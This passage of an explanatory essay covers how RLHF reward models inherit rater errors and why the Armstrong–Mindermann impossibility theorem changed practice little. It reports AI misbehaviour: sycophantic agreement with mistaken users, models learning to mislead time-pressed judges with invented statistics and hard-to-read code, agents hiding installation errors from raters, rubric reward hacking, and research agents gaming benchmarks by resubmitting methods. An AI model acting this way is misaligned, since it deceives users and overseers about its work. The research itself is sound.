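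AI feedback replaces an assumption about raters with one about the labelling model. Rawat observes that the preferences then come from the developer's principles or whatever the labelling model learned in training, rather than from a sample of people. If that model learned to favour flattery from human raters, its labels may have the same bias. Written principles could correct this, for example by instructing the model to prefer candour, but they also need interpreting. Spizzirri notes that an instruction to be both helpful and harmless contains a conflict that it does not resolve.

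*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge on the median score that several leading models give for each criterion. The median removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it would keep any bias that most of the models share.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid inferring anything from raters' choices. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and gives a reward for success. This requires no model of the rater, so the problem of confusing r with r + b does not arise.

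The goal is still one that somebody wrote down, which was the problem with the boat race in CoastRunners. The developer assumes that passing the test is what people want. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers who have a way to check answers must still decide what to reward and by how much. They may also care about style, consistency or length, and have to choose how much weight to give each.

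*Rubrics* extend this approach to tasks without a single correct answer. A rubric lists explicit criteria for quality, a language model scores the response on each one, and a formula combines the scores. For the student's question, a rubric might give three points for naming the paper's worst flaw, two for suggesting how to fix it and one for being polite. The candid reply could earn all six, while the flattering one would earn only the point for politeness. The rubric separates the two readings of the raters' labels because its writer has already decided that the student is better off with the truth.

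*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes evidence that combining rubrics with checkable rewards works better than using either alone. But a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge provided the rewards during training, and three leading models compared the results afterwards. Even when the training judge was strong, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original.

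### How DeepSeek and Moonshot combine these methods

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese laboratories, both described mixtures of these methods in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the usual reward model, which outputs only a score, with a *generative reward model*. This is a language model that is guided by rubrics and reasons about an answer while evaluating it. The same network writes and judges the answers, and DeepSeek trains both abilities together. DeepSeek reports that this works better than its earlier approach and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

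Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) combined checkable rewards with a rubric that the model used to criticise its own answers. Its successor, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), uses rules to score reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable solutions. For general tasks, it uses generative reward models that follow what the company calls "Kimi's internal value criteria", which include helpfulness, relevance, appropriate detail and aesthetic quality. Moonshot uses several rubrics so that the model cannot succeed by exploiting just one.

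Other laboratories may combine the methods differently, but in these two cases developers rely less on human comparisons than in 2017 and more on their own criteria. A company that trains its models this way can overrule the 73% of raters who chose flattery, but it has to decide for itself whether those raters were wrong.

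## Errors in trained models that trace back to human feedback

The theory predicts that a reward model will learn people's errors as if they were people's values. Researchers have looked for this failure using questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's preferences, so that they can check whether raters preferred a wrong answer. The failure does occur, although it is often mild and hard to separate from other faults. For example, a reward model trained on too few comparisons can also go wrong, but more comparisons would fix that. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only errors that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

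### Agreeing with users who are wrong

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by as much as 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

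The developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the labels. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public comparison data and had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features. They then fitted a formula to predict which reply the rater chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

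Users are often right, and a good reply will then agree with them, so this does not show that the raters were mistaken. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts on whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. The gap in the table below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

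| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers imagining they had written the request | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena users clearly favoured replies that endorsed invalid claims about morality or relationships. More votes from the same users would only measure this preference more precisely. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the opposite, so different data might help, but a developer would have to decide which group to trust. Someone must also judge which moral claims are invalid, because the votes do not record this.

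Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 factual misconceptions. For each one, they produced a reply that agreed with the user as persuasively as possible. The reward model preferred this reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the persuasive falsehood 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

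The crowd workers did not hold these misconceptions themselves, so they were not favouring replies that matched their own beliefs. They had no internet access and presumably couldn't tell which reply was true. Collecting more votes on each question will help if most raters recognise the truth. But if a persuasive falsehood fools the majority, more votes from similar raters will make the wrong answer look more certain. Letting raters look up the facts might correct it.

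### How training enlarges a bias

As in the example of the flattering reply, training can turn a small bias in the scores into a large one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. Under the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, training changes that probability by

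p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) over the starting model's agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over its other replies, and Z is the average over all its replies. The score is r, and τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training therefore increases agreement whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. The effect is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

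The exponential gives the highest scores so much weight that the average score can be a poor guide to what training will do. Suppose a model corrects a false belief half the time and agrees with it the other half. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 4, so agreeing replies average only 0.4. With τ at 10, training lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 49%, and an engineer who tested only such light training would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy. But the rate rises to 70% with τ at 1, and to 98% with τ at 0.5.

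Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this shifted the trained models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. Results from Claude 2 were less consistent. Sharma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Claude 2 give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies contained users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

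### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI first admitted, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

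More user feedback of the same kind would have strengthened the case for releasing the update. Before the launch, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

OpenAI later decided that this approval had misled it, citing its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In the example of the student who asks whether her paper is ready, this means deciding that the raters who chose flattery were wrong. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would be a different kind of data. Some users may well regret having enjoyed the flattery. But treating later satisfaction as a better guide than immediate pleasure is itself a normative assumption,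 although a widely shared one.

### Answers that convince people who are short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each, and paid both groups more for correct judgments.

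They trained the reading model with two reward models, one built for the task and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human labels for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
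|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The reading model learned to invent statistics and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests the judges thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

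Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage text, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible. Wen's explanation was that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full passage either, but Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help.

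They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their results make the original figures a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

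More comparisons could not have fixed the fault in the reading task, because a reward model cannot learn to check an argument against a passage it was not given. Supplying the passage apparently fixed it. This required no theory of human bias, since everyone involved already agreed that a correct answer was better than a wrong one.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can lack the facts they need even when they have plenty of time. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose work raters can only partly see. In one example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and can suppress the error messages.

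Suppose that each attempt to install the software succeeds half the time. In this invented example, a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −4, a failure that the agent hides −5, and doing nothing 0. Installing the software with errors visible is then worth 1 on average, and installing it with errors hidden is worth 0.5, so the agent should leave the errors visible.

A rater who sees no error message cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid one, she values what she sees at −0.5, compared with −4 for a visible error. Hiding errors therefore seems to be worth 2.75 on average, and RLHF will train the agent to hide them. Showing errors would look better only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

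Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which an agent prints long logs because silence would look like idleness, even though the user would rather not read them. They proved that the trained agent must show at least one of these faults if no behaviour both is best and looks best to the rater. This holds even with unlimited comparisons from a rater who makes only random errors in weighing what she believes happened.

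Engineers could try to correct for what the rater believes. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the best behaviour, while a method that knew the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was consistent with several reward functions with different best behaviours. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Only the average value she puts on the two cases can be inferred from her choices, and any pair of values with that average fits them.

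This is a true identification problem, but its cause differs from that of the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Showing the rater the full log would solve it, whereas a rater who prefers flattery may already have all the relevant information.

### Pushing an imperfect score too far

Some failures would occur even if raters never made a mistake, because a language model can exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

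Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of the human, trained smaller ones on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Since the large model's scores counted as the truth, every error came from the smaller models. They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. The true score followed two simple curves:

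- d(α − βd) when they picked the best of many replies
- d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning

α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly exploitation reduces the gain. Each method has its own fitted values for both. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the first curve peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10, although the smaller model's score keeps rising.

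Later experiments confirm that the problem persists, but its size depends on the reward model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same mathematics model against several reward models. Its average accuracy on two benchmarks started at 66.9% and ended at 67.8% with a standard reward model, 74.0% with the researchers' own design, and 48.0% with a design intended to filter out irrelevant information. In that last case, the predicted reward also diverged sharply from the truth.

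More data usually reduces this kind of failure, as it did for Gao and colleagues, so overoptimisation alone is not evidence for the impossibility result. The two problems can also occur separately. A reward model that predicted every rater perfectly would have no prediction errors for a language model to exploit, but it would still reproduce the raters' biases.

### Answer length and other shortcuts

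A reward model may also learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers, and length is the best-known example. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. In Yang and colleagues' mathematical tests, however, ordinary reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. A general human preference for longer answers could not explain both results.

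Whether more data would help depends on what causes the shortcut. If long answers happened to be better in a small sample, a larger and more varied sample will weaken the association. If raters choose the longer answer even when its content is no better, collecting more of their choices will preserve the association.

Yang and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the replies that raters had preferred and 20% of those they had rejected. When only one reply in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred reply about 94% of the time. The phrase had not influenced the raters, because the researchers added it afterwards, but more data produced in the same way would have made it look just as important. If the researchers had added the phrase to replies at random before raters judged them, the comparisons would have shown that it did not matter.

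A standard reward model agreed with raters 70.6% of the time when the training data and tests were unaltered, but only 59.2% of the time when it was trained on the altered data and the tests contained the phrase. For Yang and colleagues' design, agreement fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. The design splits its internal description of a reply into two parts, calculates the score from only one of them, and penalises that part for holding more information than it needs. But the altered labels do not show that the phrase is irrelevant, so the design is not guaranteed to discard every shortcut of this kind.

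### Repairs and the judgements they add

Developers can improve raters' knowledge by hiring experts, allowing more time, or having a language model point out flaws and write test cases. They can also have two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and researchers have found that such debates can lead judges to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues caution that most studies of AI help for raters have not tested it on errors subtle enough to mislead people. All these methods assume that raters would choose the truth if they could recognise it, so they should help with the hard misconceptions but are less likely to help with users who enjoy being flattered.

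Other repairs override the labels. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of Claude 2's reward model without changing the labels or collecting new comparisons. They began each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Replies chosen with this version were consistently less sycophantic.

Researchers also tested how much a better reward model could reduce sycophancy. For each of the hardest misconceptions, they generated 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then selected the best reply. When the ordinary reward model made the selection, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. With a hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% were, presumably because some sets contained no truthful reply. The researchers could make this comparison only because they already knew which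 beliefs were false.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies. This makes the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the example with the charming replies, the penalty would be about 0.85 when τ is 1, which would bring agreement back to 50%. Someone still has to decide which of the user's beliefs are false and which replies endorse them. Reward models that score length and quality separately need a similar decision about length.

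Written criteria can introduce new biases as well as remove old ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. A small language model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions trained on rubrics that played them down. When they selected values at random, the effects went in both directions.

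### Recent measurements and targeted training

Sycophancy remained measurable in 2026, and not all of it came from training on human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was a different user. Better comparisons might make models less responsive to such cues, but so might changing what a deployed assistant sees.

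Developers can reduce such failures directly once they have a way to measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in small open models. The agents read the literature, devised training methods and tried to improve the models' scores on several benchmarks. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged its general abilities.

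The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers that did not give in to the user. In two single runs on this failure, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the researchers could not revise theirs.

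In another test, an agent designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. About 2,400 examples raised its score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Meta had used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train the chat version of Llama 2, though the two projects had different aims and the early version of Claude had already received some relevant training. The result suggests that relatively few well-chosen examples can do much to correct a failure once somebody has specified it.

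People set that specification when they chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, so they decided in advance that giving in to a mistaken user was an error. Some of the agents also tried to exploit the measurements. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target to work towards when no benchmark measures a failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, on hard-to-supervise tasks, AI research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident. A bias shared by raters and benchmark writers could go unnoticed in the same way, because a model that had learned it would still pass every benchmark.

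## Why the results changed reward modelling so little

Developers have mostly dealt with errors from human feedback one at a time, changing the instructions, data or criteria after someone noticed a fault. They could have started from the theory, since Christiano warned in 2015 that even a perfect record of people's choices would not separate their values from their mistakes. The papers that established RLHF for language models show little sign of that theory, even though some of the people who wrote them knew it well.

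### The citation record

Three papers from 2022 set the pattern for training chatbots on human feedback. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) described an assistant trained on crowd workers' comparisons. *Constitutional AI*, also from Anthropic, replaced some of those comparisons with ones made by a model. None of the three cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

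A missing citation is weak evidence, because Bai and colleagues also do not cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, although their method descends from it. The passages in these papers where the theorem would have been relevant are more informative.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote at length about whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. They had hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors' choices depended on the instructions, on who gave them and on being paid. They also noted that OpenAI's customers might want something their own users do not, such as more time spent on a platform. They mentioned the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between aligning a model with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, a distinction close to the question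 behind the theorem. They said they had chosen inferred intentions "for simplicity" and called for more research.

Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless", and mostly let crowd workers interpret the words for themselves. They then checked whether the reward model's scores predicted the workers' choices at the right rates, for example whether workers preferred one reply 73% of the time when the gap in score implied that they would. The scores did well on this test, especially for helpfulness. But a reward model that passes it is a small version of Christiano's lookup table. It predicts what raters will choose, and would do so equally well whether they valued flattery or were merely swayed by it.

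More recent changes in practice seem to have had other causes too. When DeepSeek and Moonshot described relying less on human comparisons, they named practical advantages, such as better results and fewer annotations.

Theorists still use the theorem, but it has stayed largely within theoretical research. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, cites it alongside work on corrupted rewards and overoptimisation.

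### Where the results did have an effect

The results most clearly influenced attempts to learn people's biases. In their conclusion, Armstrong and Mindermann praised an early version of Shah and colleagues' study, then an anonymous submission, as a promising first try.

The theorem also added to existing work on identifiability. Ng and Russell had described the ambiguity of rewards in 2000, and Amin and Singh had divided it into two kinds in 2016. Armstrong and Mindermann presented the ambiguity in their theorem as a third kind, which arises when people act irrationally. Skalse and his colleagues later worked out in detail what various kinds of data leave undetermined about rewards. That research would probably have gone ahead without the theorem, since much of it concerns cases where the observer already knows the person's planner.

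*Assistance games* also address uncertainty about what people want, but they came first. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the reward from what she does, which gives her a reason to act informatively. If she wants a quiet desk, she might walk past a noisy one to show the machine that she does not want it.

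Leike and colleagues criticised this game on two grounds in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The machine starts with beliefs about which reward functions are likely, so somebody has to specify those beliefs instead of the reward function. The game also assumes that the person can observe her own reward function, in which case she could write it down. They still credited the game with the insights that a machine can pursue a reward it does not directly observe and that the main difficulty is finding efficient ways to communicate what the user wants.

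Armstrong spent years trying to get around his own result. In his 2019 research agenda, he proposed building a person's utility function from the partial preferences in her mental models, such as her sense that one imagined outcome is better than another. Her views about her own preferences would help settle conflicts among these partial preferences. In 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, a company that worked on getting machines to extend human concepts correctly to new situations.

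Since 2025 several papers have raised related doubts about RLHF itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines what it would mean for a rater's preferences to be rational. It reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. For example, a rater might prefer that a robot take the short path along a cliff if they think it never slips, but the long way round if they think it is clumsy. The paper argues that raters should ideally have in mind the best agent that training could produce, because a less capable agent that learned to take the cliff path could fall.

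Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether raters' answers are preferences before asking how to combine them. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* likewise recommends treating RLHF as a way of measuring people that is subject to measurement error. Both papers describe the assumptions they criticise as standard, which suggests that practice had still not changed much.

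### The designers knew about the theorem

Ignorance of the impossibility results cannot explain the choices of the people who designed reward modelling. In their acknowledgements, Armstrong and Mindermann thank Christiano, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons. Christiano and Leike also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

An acknowledgement may reflect little more than a conversation. But *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which Leike and Legg wrote with four others in 2018, cites the theorem directly and concedes that inverse reinforcement learning is impossible to solve "in full generality".

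Leike and colleagues treated this as a shortcoming of inverse reinforcement learning. Yet they also described inverse reinforcement learning as one form of reward modelling, in which the feedback consists of demonstrations. Whether other kinds of feedback escape the problem therefore depends on the two assumptions behind their proposal:

- "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy."
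- For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

The first assumption rests on the intuition that most humans can learn what others intend. This involves many vague concepts, but machine learning had already worked for vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples.

Armstrong and Mindermann had taken the same fact as evidence that people share normative assumptions. Both papers could be right, because a network trained on human judgements might pick up those shared assumptions from the labels. But this works only if the labels are right about what people want, just as labels on photographs have to be right about which animals are dogs.

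Leike and colleagues seem to have taken this largely for granted. They wrote that with infinite data of the right kind, a large enough model could learn the correct reward function, if necessary as a lookup table. Christiano had used a lookup table to make nearly the opposite point, but his listed what a person would do. Leike and colleagues' table contains the correct rewards, so there is nothing left to infer. A real set of comparisons records what people do, as Christiano's table did, but engineers treat it as a noisy version of a table of correct rewards.

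Leike and colleagues noticed a related difficulty. People are bad at giving numerical rewards, and often reward an agent for improving instead of for doing well. Leike and colleagues wanted algorithms that would learn how each person gives feedback, but asked how an algorithm could learn to interpret feedback if it could not already interpret any. They suggested starting with familiar kinds, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using those to learn the others. This amounts to choosing a planner for the familiar kinds and hoping that it is good enough for the algorithm to learn how people give the other kinds.

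Many engineers who later adopted RLHF may never have come across the theorem. That would explain why they did not discuss it, but not why RLHF's designers went ahead with the method.

### A narrower aim

The designers said they were attempting something more modest than learning human values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* aims to let one user communicate what she wants from one agent "for the task at hand". It sets aside whose preferences should count. Leike and colleagues compared their attitude to that of physicists, who have not unified gravity with the other forces but can still fly to the moon. Ouyang and colleagues similarly claimed only to have aligned a model with a particular group of people for a particular application.

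For some tasks this is a complete answer to the theorem. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, they didn't need a theory of human irrationality, because the people comparing the clips knew what a backflip looked like and had no reason to prefer anything else.

But the 2018 proposal was broad in some respects. Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modelling would be a "one-stop solution" to a class of safety problems, including agents that resist being switched off. They wanted it to work for machines that outperform people in many fields, and mentioned running a business as a possible task. Christiano also used running a company as his example of a task that people perform too irrationally for a crude model of their errors to be adequate.

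The narrow aim is a well-documented reason for starting with comparisons in games and robotics, but a weaker reason for keeping the same assumption about raters for a chatbot that gives advice on almost anything.

### Judging results instead of watching people

Another possible explanation is that the theorem concerns observers who watch people act, whereas RLHF asks people what they think of a result. Leike and colleagues gave the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning. Telling a machine this is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

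Judging also avoids some of the mistakes that spoil inferences from behaviour. The writer who put off her paper until the ninth day misled an observer because of how she planned. If she had been asked to choose between a finished calendar with the paper done on the first day and one with it done on the last, she would probably have picked the first. With comparisons, engineers also know exactly which options the rater considered, which Freedman and colleagues' robots had to guess.

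A judgement is still something a person does, however. Jeon, Milli and Dragan made this explicit in a 2020 paper on what they called *reward-rational choice*. They treated many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, which may be implicit. Each choice c stands for some behaviour by the robot, ψ(c), and the person chooses c with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))).

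Here r is her reward function, β measures her reliability, and the sum runs over every option c′ she could have chosen. When a person demonstrates a task, her options are all the ways she could have done it. When she switches off a robot, her options are to stop it or let it carry on. If stopping is worth 0 to her, carrying on is worth −2 and β is 1, she will press the switch about 88% of the time. When she compares two clips, her options are the two clips, and with β equal to 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

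The formula lets a machine combine very different kinds of evidence about the same reward function, but all of them depend on a planner, here a Boltzmann-rational one. Replacing demonstrations with comparisons changes what people choose between, and probably makes their errors smaller on tasks where they can see the whole result, but it still requires an assumption about how they choose. The designers clearly preferred judgements for the reasons in their second assumption, but those reasons do not exempt judgements from the theorem.

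### Assumptions learned from human text

A language model's training text contains an enormous number of human opinions about what counts as a mistake. People write that they regret eating the cake, that a friend is only being polite, or that a colleague always underestimates how long things take. The model might acquire from this text the shared normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must have, and a modest amount of feedback might then be enough to make it use them.

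*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* anticipated something like this in 2018. Leike and colleagues thought that alignment might become easier once agents had learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because users would not have to teach these from scratch. They also warned that a machine without human habits of thought might generalise in surprising ways, no matter how many labels it received.

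InstructGPT provided some evidence that raters' feedback drew on what the model had already learned from text. Ouyang and colleagues trained its reward model on about 33,000 prompts, almost all in English. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the original GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began telling the story. InstructGPT also answered questions about code, although very little of the feedback involved code. The raters had presumably not taught it French or programming.

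*Constitutional AI* relied on pre-training even more, because a model can apply a principle about harm only if it already knows roughly what people consider harmful. But the same paper acknowledged that, beyond training its assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, Anthropic had left their behaviour to patterns from pre-training that it did not directly control, and called these patterns something of a black box. If the patterns include normative assumptions, nobody chose them, and they may reflect people's enjoyment of flattery as well as their disapproval of it.

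Pre-training also can't explain why researchers chose reward modelling in the first place, because the 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, with programs that hadn't been pre-trained on text. It may help to explain why the method later worked so well for chatbots, but even that is largely conjecture, since successful generalisation doesn't show which assumptions a model has learned.

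### A warning without a method

One of the three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission predicted that it might have little influence. The reviewer pointed out that researchers already knew rewards were ambiguous, that existing methods performed well enough, and that the paper offered few solutions. The other two thought it would encourage new research on human irrationality and normative assumptions, and all three reviewers were partly right.

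The theorem shows that an observer needs an assumption about how people choose, and reward modelling already had one, the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem does not show whether that model is better or worse than other assumptions, or how much harm it does, so an engineer could accept the theorem and change nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann granted that existing methods could perform well on many well-specified problems, and left the search for better assumptions to future work.

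Some of that work followed, including Shah and colleagues' attempt to learn biases and Knox and colleagues' proposal that raters judge by regret. Yet in 2025, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* still described the older assumption, that raters consider only what happened in each clip, as standard. The lack of an alternative may explain why little changed in the first few years, but developers kept the standard assumption after alternatives appeared, probably because nobody had shown that an alternative produced a noticeably better chatbot.

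Rawat's survey suggests a broader explanation, which is that economists mostly want models that help them understand the world, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly want a policy that works. Economists' central question is therefore whether data can distinguish the true model from its rivals. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually had simulators that produce as much data as they like, so they have worried more about whether an algorithm will find a good policy before the computing budget runs out. Rawat discusses RLHF in this survey, which covers methods for finding good policies, and leaves inferring preferences from behaviour to a companion survey.

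If two very different sets of preferences fit the same data, an economist would have a failed study, but an engineer might still have a successful product. This could plausibly explain why the theorem seemed less urgent to engineers, but it is a generalisation about two fields, and Leike and colleagues plainly understood the identification problem. The explanation also fits RLHF imperfectly, because no simulator can produce unlimited human judgements.

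### Measurable progress

The best-supported reason, which developers themselves gave, is that RLHF improved their models measurably and cheaply.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They warned that companies might not adopt a method with a high *alignment tax*, their term for the abilities a model loses when developers align it, but they found that they could avoid most of the loss. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved their larger models on almost every standard test. Crowd workers preferred their best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers cautioned against reading much into this.

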